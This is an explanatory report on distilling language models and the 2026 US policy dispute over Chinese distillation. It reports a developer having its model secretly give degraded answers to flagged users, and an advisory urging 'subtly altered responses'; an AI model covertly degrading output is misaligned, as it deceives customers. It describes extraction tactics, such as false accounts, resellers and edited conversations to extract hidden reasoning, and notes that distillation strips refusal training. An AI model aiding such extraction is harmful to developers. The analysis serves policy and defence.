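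T is a "temperature" by which the developer divides both models' scores before computing pᵢ and qᵢ. This brings the probabilities closer together, so the small ones count for more. For example, if the teacher's scores are 6 for "BMW", 3 for "garbage truck" and 0 for "carrot", the probabilities are 95, 4.7 and 0.2 per cent at a temperature of 1, and 67, 24 and 9 per cent at a temperature of 3. Dividing by T also reduces the first term's effect on the student's weights by a factor of about T², so the developer multiplies that term by T² to compensate. The second term always uses a temperature of 1.

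On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The small network made only 74 when it also learned to match the large one's probabilities. In another experiment, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they corrected its bias against that digit, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. The large network's probabilities for the other digits evidently contained enough information for the small one to learn what a 3 looks like.

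This method requires the teacher's scores. A company has these for its own models, and anyone can compute them for an open-weight model. Developers of closed models have good reason to hide their models' scores.

### Training on sampled text

A customer who sees only finished text can still distil a model. The customer collects questions, sends them through the API and stores the answers. It then discards the bad ones, which is easiest in mathematics and programming because a computer can check the results. Finally, it trains the student to predict each stored answer one token at a time, with this loss:

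L = −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the question, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student gives that token after reading everything before it. Training needs no access to the teacher's weights or scores, and the two models can have entirely different designs.

An answer shows which token the teacher chose at each step, but not the probabilities of the alternatives. Over many answers, the teacher's more likely choices appear more often, so training still moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities. Even a small set of answers can be useful. Khaleej Times describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to further train an Alibaba model.

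The most valuable text is the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before its final answer. The answer to a competition problem may be a single number, but the mathematics examples in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the Chinese developer's first major reasoning model, averaged about 6,100 tokens each, and the student learns from every token. *Position* (2026) argues that a student trained only on answers may match its teacher on typical questions but fail on longer problems or new combinations, because the answers omit the intermediate steps.

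Some parts of a trace matter more than others. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) corrupted selected sentences in a small reasoning model's traces and trained a student on them. The student lost much more accuracy when the corrupted sentences were those in which the teacher backtracked than when they were chosen at random. A finished textbook solution usually leaves out such false starts, which may be why traces teach something that ordinary text does not.

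### What $40,000 buys

Suppose a developer buys 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each, at a price of $10 per million tokens:

800,000 × 5,000 = 4 billion tokens

4,000 million tokens × $10 = $40,000

The quantities are realistic, since DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models using 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. The bill would be higher in practice, because DeepSeek generated several answers to each reasoning question and kept only the correct ones. A developer that kept one answer in four would pay $160,000.

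Training the student takes little compute. Three passes through 4.3 billion tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model require about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token. That is less than a thousandth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, so distillation adds almost nothing to the total counted toward a compute threshold.

But the $40,000 leaves out most of the cost of a good model. The student must already be a strong base model, and someone has to pay to pre-train it. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, whose base version it developed into R1, at $5.6 million. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI call this figure misleading because it excludes the cost of data obtained through distillation. At $10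 per million tokens, though, even several billion tokens would add only tens of thousands of dollars. The larger omission is what the American developers spent to make their models capable of producing that data.

A developer that wants its model to do more than imitate a teacher model also needs reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes successful approaches more likely. DeepSeek estimated that this stage and its data cost $294,000 for R1 and an experimental predecessor, at chip rental prices. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond existing abilities may require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Serving a distilled model to users also requires chips.

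### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek tested the two approaches on the same base model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-32B, and published the results in January 2025. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems, and the other on the 800,000 examples from R1, with no reinforcement learning. The experiment did not violate any company's terms of service, because R1 was DeepSeek's own model.

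| Test (per cent correct) | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled model did better on every test and cost far less to train, though it still did worse than its teacher. The comparison covers only one base model and one method of reinforcement learning, and methods have improved since. It is still strong evidence that a developer with a mid-sized model and few chips gains more by distilling from a good teacher than by training without one.

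The result also depends on the quality of the student model, so two companies could buy identical answers and end up with very different products. The same examples raised a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to only 28.9 per cent on AIME, one with 7 billion to 55.5 per cent and one with 14 billion to 69.7 per cent.

### Which abilities transfer

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reported that open models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but improved little in factual accuracy, programming or problem solving. The study predates public reasoning models, and DeepSeek's results have since overtaken its finding on problem solving, but not its finding on factual accuracy.

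Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, used invented facts and an invented skill to study the two separately. The facts were 25 tables that each assigned a random digit to every pair of digits, so a model could only memorise them. To show the skill, a model had to combine look-ups. Every student first learned 20 of the tables and how to chain look-ups in a simple sequence. Some teachers then learned the other five tables, while others learned to solve branching problems, in which a model must hold one result while it works out another.

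Tang and Yang used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token. Averaged over four models, students of the skilled teachers solved 79.1 per cent of branching problems with structures they had never seen. A control group distilled from a teacher with no extra ability solved 0.7 per cent. Students of the teachers that knew more facts correctly answered only 13.1 per cent of questions about the new tables, and 0.5 per cent when they had to combine several new facts. On real questions, the method raised competition mathematics scores by 6.5 percentage points but did not improve factual recall.

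This result depends on how the loss measures the gap between the two models. The main experiment used reverse KL divergence, which weights each possible token by the probability the student assigns it. The student assigns almost no probability to tokens that express a fact it has never learned, so those tokens hardly affect the loss. When Tang and Yang switched to forward KL, which weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities, much of the factual transfer returned. Training on text sampled through an API is mathematically close to minimizing forward KL, so the title of their paper is not evidence that API customers cannot copy facts.

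Larger experiments gave more mixed results. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) tested distillation in the stage between general pre-training and final refinement, where forward and reverse KL both improved reasoning but worsened factual recall. In pre-training, moderate use of forward KL improved both reasoning and recall. Across these studies, reasoning transfers readily, but whether facts transfer depends on the loss and the stage of training.

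Students can also inherit a teacher's faults. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026), a teacher tuned too narrowly to one task produced a student that excelled at that task but did much worse on others, even though teacher and student came from different model families. The same study found that an 8-billion-parameter specialist was a better teacher than a 14-billion-parameter general model, so the largest model is not always the best one to copy.

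Safety training is less likely to survive distillation. Savani and colleagues note that distilled models often lose their teacher's resistance to harmful requests. This is the best security argument for restricting distillation, since a student model may learn to write attack programs without learning to refuse requests for them. But the argument applies to any distilled model, whatever its developer's nationality.

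None of these experiments measures how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese developers have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with those developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### Hidden reasoning and altered answers

The simplest defence is to withhold the reasoning trace or show only a summary. This removes the most useful training material, but honest users also lose access to the full trace. A programmer cannot see where the reasoning behind a wrong answer failed, and a researcher cannot study how the model reached a conclusion.

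Savani and colleagues proposed antidistillation sampling, which leaves the trace visible but makes it bad training material. When the teacher chooses its next token, it uses an adjusted score:

score = (log p_teacher) / τ + λ × Δ

The first term is the teacher's ordinary preference, with τ as the temperature. Δ estimates how much training on that token would harm a student, and λ sets how much that estimate counts. To compute Δ, the developer keeps two copies of a small stand-in student and shifts the weights of one slightly in the direction that makes it worse at, for example, mathematics. If the worsened copy gives a token a higher probability than the normal copy does, training on that token should make a real student worse in the same way.

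They tested the method with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a student from a different model family than the stand-in. The teacher could still answer 70 per cent of questions correctly while its traces left the student worse than it would have been without distillation. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect only when the teacher's own accuracy fell to 20 per cent. In another approach, the developer rewrites traces before releasing them. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that this cut students' scores on a test of general knowledge to about 10 per cent, close to random guessing.

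Altered sampling can make the text worse for every reader. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that antidistillation sampling sometimes made a model switch to another language while answering a question in English. *Hiding in Plain Sight* shows traces that end in random characters or repeat one character over and over. The teacher's accuracy doesn't capture this damage, because an unreadable trace can still lead to the right answer.

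A developer can spare most customers by altering answers only for those it suspects of distillation, but anyone it wrongly suspects will then get altered answers without knowing it. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised for having Claude Fable 5 give degraded answers, without notice, to requests flagged as suspected distillation. Researchers and competitors had objected that this could spoil evaluations and legitimate work. Anthropic promised to have a weaker model answer such requests instead, and to make the change visible to customers.

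Three months later, the advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts. Secrecy can help, because a real distiller who is warned can stop using the data. But a customer can at least complain about a visible refusal, while secret alteration lets a developer disadvantage a competitor or critic in a way that neither the customer nor a regulator could easily detect.

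### Marks, account checks and preserved thinking

A statistical watermark can help to prove distillation afterwards, though it does not prevent it. It slightly biases the teacher's word choices towards patterns that readers do not notice but the owner can test for. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested whether watermarks survive distillation by training students on text from watermarked models. It detected the watermark in 79 to 81 per cent of these students' texts, and falsely in 1.3 to 1.4 per cent of texts from control students, whose teachers had no watermark. A sample of 200 texts should therefore yield about 160 detections if the student's teacher was watermarked and about three if it was not.

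One drawback of a mark is that it slightly changes the text honest users receive. Its main weakness is that it cannot cover answers collected before the developer introduced it, a limit that *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) points out.

Developers use account checks to try to stop distillers from collecting model outputs. Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because distillers exploited these routes most often. Students, researchers and young companies therefore face more checks than large corporate customers do. The US agencies also advise developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, though a start-up's account would look much the same on the day it launches a product.

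Anthropic also defends against distillation in conversations with several turns. Claude's API returns its reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next message so that the model can build on it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, distillers commonly alter earlier parts of a conversation to extract this reasoning. The API now returns an error if the instructions, tools or messages before any piece of reasoning have changed. On several models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it.

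Many honest developers also edit conversations, for example to shorten a long one or to add a tool halfway through. They must now either change their software or tell the API to discard the affected reasoning. Discarding it may cause the model to produce many more tokens, which the customer pays for. Anthropic has released tools for the most common edits.

The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four other models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Two start-ups with identical software can therefore face different rules because one signed up a week earlier. Anthropic says it limits the check this way because it sees most distillation-related abuse in new accounts. That reason fits the rule's purpose, but the rule still burdens newcomers and not their established competitors.

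### Inferring distillation from account records

Any penalty for distillation must rest on the teacher's account records, tests of the suspected student, or both. The records are the more direct evidence because they can show hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on a request for careful data analysis that would look harmless on its own. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed three such campaigns to Chinese developers. It linked accounts through their internet addresses, shared payment methods and synchronised timing. It then connected them to particular companies through data attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior staff. In one case, the timing also fitted the company's published product plans.

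Such evidence can be strong on who sent the prompts, but it doesn't show what they did with the answers. A company may send a competitor's model thousands of similar prompts to compare it with its own model, or use it for ordinary programming. The US agencies report that one of the Chinese developers they accuse of distillation also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, for its internal software work. Resellers add another difficulty because many unrelated customers' traffic can pass through one network of accounts.

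The records also belong to Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused. Anthropic described its indicators and expressed high confidence in its conclusions, but did not publish the underlying data. Although it had legitimate reasons to withhold the data, including customers' privacy and the danger of teaching distillers what to avoid, the accused companies cannot answer evidence they have not seen.

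### Inferring distillation from the model

An outsider can instead look for traces of the teacher in the student. The obvious test is to measure how well the suspected student predicts text from various possible teachers. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, showed that this works badly, because some models' text is simply easier to predict. Their solution is to compare the student with an earlier version of itself:

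score = (earlier version's loss on the teacher's text) − (student's loss on the same text)

Suppose the student's loss fell from 1.20 to 0.95 on model A's text and from 0.80 to 0.75 on model B's. The student still predicts B's text better, but its loss fell by 0.25 on A's text and only 0.05 on B's, so A is more likely to be the teacher.

Rawat and colleagues distilled 24 student models and kept the 19 that improved. They then tried to identify each model's teacher from four candidates, so random guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

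| True teacher | Identified from the student alone (%) | Identified with an earlier version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.6 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 100 |

These near-perfect results come from easy conditions. Each student had one teacher and learned from it in the last stage of training, whereas a commercial developer may use several teachers at different stages. The test also needs a suitable earlier version and the student's token probabilities, which outsiders can usually get only for open-weight models. One author works at OpenAI, which has an interest in such tests, though the team published its code.

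Other tests have different gaps. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* describes one that always assigns the student to one of the candidate teachers, even if the student is innocent. *Watermark Basins* (2026) presents a way to look for a watermark through API access alone, which was also tested on innocent models. The paper reports that the evidence weakens if the examiner's questions come from a different field than the copied answers.

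Even a correct stylistic match does not prove that the developer broke any rule, because it cannot by itself show whether the copying was accidental or deliberate. Model-written text is common on the web, so a company that gathers web pages for pre-training will collect some of it. DeepSeek said that the data for V3's base model came only from web pages and e-books, but that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It denied deliberately adding such answers in the final phase of pre-training. This explanation is plausible, but it does not cover post-training, where most distillation takes place.

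The resemblance may also be indirect. When Rawat and colleagues applied their method to Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the best match was DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. If R1 had been distilled from an American model, QwQ could resemble that model even if Alibaba had never queried it. The US advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that a Chinese company distilled, although OpenAI publishes that model's weights, so anyone can use it without a false account.

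Errors matter more when an authority tests many companies. If 4 of 40 developers have distilled a protected model, a test that detects 90 per cent of the guilty and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the innocent will flag, on average, 3.6 guilty developers and 1.8 innocent ones, so a third of those flagged will be innocent. An authority that tests only the companies it already suspects may test fewer innocent ones, but it will never discover whether the others also distilled the model.

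*Poster* (2026) proposes a procedure that combines the two kinds of evidence. The teacher's owner gives an auditor the questions that the suspect sent through the API, and the auditor checks whether the suspect's model shows signs of having trained on the teacher's reasoning for those questions. A match would connect the requests to the training. The result depends on whether the owner has identified the right accounts, so the auditor would also need to check the records.

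Government findings need the same scrutiny. The NSA, CISA and FBI state in their advisory that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The models they list include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, eight months after R1 and after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and been careless about the dates, or they may have attributed some of the activity to the wrong models. An accused company would need to see the underlying records to find out which.

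## 2026: accusations of distillation and who faces penalties

A developer that catches a competitor training on its model's answers can close the competitor's accounts and sue for breach of contract. During 2026, American developers and officials increasingly described such training by Chinese companies as a threat to national security. That made it a possible ground for penalties that only a government can impose, such as Entity List restrictions and asset freezes.

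### From breach of contract to national security

The suspicion was at least a year old. In early 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*. OpenAI made similar allegations to members of Congress in February 2026. Later that month Anthropic published figures. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three Chinese developers:

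| Company | Exchanges | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Programming, coordinating tools |

These numbers are a poor measure of what each company gained. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges, but some of its prompts asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning. Other prompts asked for inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach DeepSeek's own models to avoid those subjects. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

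In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. TechSpot's *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* reports 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which would not be unusual for a programmer. The accusation therefore depends on evidence linking the accounts to one another and to Alibaba.

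The White House had adopted the developers' view in April. In a memo, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation. He promised to share intelligence with American companies and explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. On safety, Anthropic warned that copied models would lack safeguards against biological weapons and cyberattacks. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios instead mentioned guardrails meant to keep answers ideologically neutral. It also notes that the memo came a month before President Trump was due in Beijing to seek economic concessions.

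The State Department then sent a cable accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. Anthropic had named the same three companies. Lawfare doubted that the White House plan would worry Chinese developers.

The threats became more specific in July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an investigation into Chinese theft of intellectual property. He wrote on 23 July that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when covert distillation becomes theft, but he did not explain at what point it does.

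### What the September advisory claims

In September the NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies already named. They claimed that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy and "not merely a supplement". The agencies made these specific allegations:

| Company | Period | Allegation |
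|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Distilled 12 American models to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | From mid-2025 | Used GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve programming and customer-service dialogue |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Used Claude and Gemini models to improve M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Used Claude and GPT-5 models to improve Step 4's programming |
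| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus models |

The advisory also describes the methods. The companies reached American models through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid where requests came from. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and used software that switched to another route when a model developer blocked one. They also checked the quality of the answers to see whether the model developer had altered them.

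For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the US intelligence advisory lists the models and skills without explaining how the agencies know, although The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stressed how detailed the document was. The advisory's account of DeepSeek cites only the company's own technical report. The agencies may be protecting intelligence sources or the developers' account records, but readers must largely take the attribution on trust.

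Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and suspended it for part of that month, and Moonshot had released Kimi K3 by late July. Moonshot could therefore have used Fable 5's answers only in the last weeks of training. That is feasible for post-training, but distillation from Fable 5 cannot account for the underlying model.

The claim that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy is harder to assess. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours penalties, had pointed out in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular Chinese developer. The advisory states a conclusion without estimating what share of any model's training data came from American models.

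### China's reply and the Reuters review

The Chinese embassy responded to the April memo by condemning "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies, and the Foreign Ministry called the claims groundless. In September China threatened countermeasures if the United States used the allegations to contain its AI industry, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

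Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private. Khaleej Times reports that US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Their position is close to Bessent's in principle, since both governments distinguish distillation from theft, but they disagree about which conduct counts as theft.

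Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents and found that the use of American models was widespread and often open. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, which they then refined and scored to train smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described how GPT-4o's plans for coordinating AI agents helped train a smaller model.

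These papers are better evidence than an unsourced allegation because the researchers describe their own methods. But the papers mostly concern small models, and do not show that anyone used false accounts or that flagship models depended on the same methods.

The review is also relevant to the advisory's claim that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. In January 2026 eight Chinese agencies published a manufacturing policy that supports distillation for industrial uses. The government documents encourage the technique but do not instruct companies to distil American models. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers had asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins, which suggests the developers found the boundary unclear.

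### What existing law covers

Because distillation is not illegal in itself, an American developer that wants a legal remedy has to show something more.

The most direct legal claim is for breach of the developer's terms of service, but a contract binds only those who agree to it. Tom's Hardware reports that some distillers buy records of conversations from services whose users had legitimate accounts. A company that buys such records may never have accepted the developer's terms. An American court's judgment is also hard to enforce against a company whose assets are in China.

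Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The Defend Trade Secrets Act forbids acquiring it through misrepresentation but allows reverse engineering. A developer could argue that using false accounts is misrepresentation and that its hidden reasoning traces are secret. The accused company could reply that it only studied answers the developer sells to the public. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a program to copy millions of insurance quotes could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. The court's reasoning would help a developer, but a language model is quite different from an insurance database.

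Copyright offers developers less protection. US law requires a human author, so text that a model writes on its own generally has no copyright, and OpenAI's terms give customers whatever rights exist in the output. Copyright also protects particular wording rather than the skill behind it, which is what a distiller mainly wants. Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that American developers face lawsuits from media organisations and artists whose work they allegedly trained on without permission. A developer that defends such training as fair use would find it awkward to call training on its own model's text infringement.

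Computer-fraud law may cover a banned company that returns under a false name, but it is less likely to cover a customer who has permission to use a model and trains its own model on the answers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is allowed to access information does not violate the federal computer-fraud law by using it for a forbidden purpose.

### What H.R. 8283 would add

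The main proposal for stronger penalties is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The version introduced on 15 April defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to train or improve another model. The definition applies only if the person sending the requests also gets around an access control or geographic restriction, uses false or unauthorised credentials, or breaks terms that specifically forbid training other models on the outputs. Officials could infer the purpose from evidence such as the volume and timing of the requests and their concentration on one ability.

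The bill would then require or allow four steps:

1. Assessment. Within 180 days of enactment, the State Department and the agencies that oversee exports identify foreign companies that have carried out attacks or supplied fraudulent accounts.
2. Publication. The State Department publishes a list of attackers, and the Commerce Department reports to Congress every year for three years.
3. Entity List vote. Within 210 days of enactment, a committee of officials votes on whether to add attackers, suppliers of fraudulent accounts, and affiliates with at least 50 per cent common ownership.
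4. Sanctions. The president may freeze attackers' property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with it.

The required Entity List vote covers only attacks after the assessment ends, so the campaigns alleged so far would not trigger it. If officials used the full 180 days, they would have only 30 more days to find new ones. BIS and the other agencies could still list a company under their existing powers.

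The bill would also make private terms of service part of the test for federal penalties. Suppose a Chinese start-up pays for an account under its own name, in a country where the developer allows it, and trains a small model on 1,000 answers. The bill would treat this as an attack if the developer's terms forbade such training, but not if they allowed it. A developer could therefore change who was exposed to federal penalties by rewriting its terms. In *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) describes critics who want the definition to require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for every accusation.

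As introduced, the bill would bar officials from publishing a developer's confidential information on the list without the developer's permission. This would protect customers and detection methods but also let the accuser decide how much of its evidence the public could see.

Just Security's analysis supports the bill's approach. Entity List decisions rest on undisclosed files, whereas a public list with regular reports would let Congress see whom officials had identified and whom they had penalised. It also supports the word "may" in the sanctions clause, because a president who can delay or withhold sanctions can bargain for a change in behaviour. But a president could also spare a company in return for something unrelated to distillation, as the administration did when it suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for rare earths.

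The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The bill had not become law by 15 November, when Hansen urged Congress to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). She argues that a wider lead would give American companies time to slow down and test their models more thoroughly. She accepts that distillers could open new accounts.

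A milder bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson reports that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models. NIST's director could also designate people or organisations as "entities of concern", a power that would need clear criteria if penalties later depended on the designation.

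### Penalties so far

The US government had put no company on the Entity List for distillation by late November 2026. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that the Commerce Department made no additions to the list at all between October 2025 and 23 November 2026.

The seven companies added on 23 November included Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. BIS cited a risk that the seven would divert chips, according to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The listing is part of the dispute over the cloud company Megaspeed. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would challenge the decision.

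Z.AI had been on the Entity List since January 2025 because BIS believed it was helping to modernise the Chinese military. If the September advisory is right, the listing did not stop the company from distilling billions of tokens. Model outputs sent through an API do not clearly fall under the list's controls, so a listing may hurt a developer's chip supply without closing its API accounts.

American developers' own defences seem to have had more effect. A single unnamed source familiar with Z.AI's plans told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had helped to delay GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that the company had planned to release in November, The Business Times reports. Z.AI did not immediately comment.

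The government may have held back because its evidence was not ready, no existing penalty suited the conduct, or it wanted to protect the trade truce with China. In April, a House committee report recommended that the Commerce Department consider listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. On 17 November, shortly before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, the department responded to Reuters' questions by pointing to earlier statements, including Bessent's in July. The timing is consistent with all three explanations.

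### American developers that trained on other models

American companies have also trained on other companies' models, sometimes with permission. Microsoft reported that its earlier Phi models largely distilled GPT-4, but Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Nvidia used answers from DeepSeek-R1 to train its Llama-Nemotron models in 2025, and DeepSeek's licence expressly allows distillation. Tom's Hardware relays a report that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose weights are public, to generate early training data for its Inkling model. If the US agencies are right that Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2 on GPT-4o data, some of what Inkling learned may have come indirectly from OpenAI.

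In 2023 Stanford researchers trained their Alpaca model on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. They released it for research only, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade developing competing models.

xAI, which makes Grok and competes directly with OpenAI, is a closer parallel to the Chinese companies. According to press accounts of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk testified in April 2026 that xAI had trained its models partly by distilling OpenAI's, and said that the practice was common among AI companies. The September advisory lists Grok among the models that Chinese companies distilled. The parallel is only partial, because Musk's testimony did not establish that xAI used thousands of false accounts.

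Whether the remaining difference in treatment is justified depends on the purpose of the penalties. H.R. 8283 applies only to foreign distillers and protects only models with American owners. A developer's nationality is relevant if the purpose is to preserve an American lead over China, but not if it is to prevent dangerous models without safeguards, since American student models can lose their safeguards too. Nationality also doesn't make unauthorised copying more or less unfair. The government does have one good reason to concentrate on foreign cases: OpenAI can sue xAI in an American court and enforce the judgment, but it has little prospect of doing so against DeepSeek.

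### Sales to Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore

American developers disagree about whether to serve Chinese-owned companies. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Anthropic refuses to serve the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and gives national security as its reason.

The sales were lawful even though all three parents are on the Pentagon's list, which mainly restricts military procurement. OpenAI said it allowed some Chinese-owned companies to use its services where it could enforce its protections, and Google pointed to its ban on distillation. A reasonable security argument for this approach is that a developer can monitor a customer that uses its real name and can sue it in Singapore, whereas a customer it turns away may go to a reseller that hides the customer's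 identity.

The argument against selling to subsidiaries is that a subsidiary can pass answers to its parent, and the developer has no reliable way to detect this. Revenue from these sales also gives OpenAI and Google a commercial reason to trust their protections. Anthropic gives up that revenue, but its stricter policy supports its case for tighter controls on Chinese competitors.

These differences would matter more under H.R. 8283. If an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore used false details to open a Claude account and trained a model on the answers, it would break Anthropic's access rules as soon as it opened the account. With Google, it could open an account honestly, and only the training would break the terms. Both would be attacks under the bill, but the honest account would be much easier to trace to Alibaba. A company that sells to Chinese subsidiaries might therefore supply much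 of the evidence against them, while subsidiaries that use Anthropic's models through resellers stayed hidden.

### Refusing access to competitors

Developers can act much faster than governments. The Atlantic Council reports that OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba in June 2026 over suspected distillation. Suspending affiliates makes it harder for a company to move its activity to another subsidiary. But it can also cut off staff who had nothing to do with the suspected distillation, and they have no independent body to appeal to.

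The terms of service also restrict companies outside China. A ban on using outputs to build competing models protects the developer's investment, since a competitor could otherwise copy the results of costly research for the price of API access. But almost any capable model competes with a general-purpose one, so an American start-up can break the rule even if it pays for every answer and uses its own name.

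In August, OpenAI announced that it intended to cut off access for Cursor, a popular American programming tool, after SpaceX, which also owns xAI, bought the company. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the cutoff date.

OpenAI had an obvious commercial motive, because it sells its own programming assistant and would have been supplying a competitor. But the risk of distillation could also justify the cut-off. A tool like Cursor handles large volumes of programming questions and answers, and a new owner could use them to train Grok in ways OpenAI would struggle to detect. Musk's testimony makes that concern less speculative.

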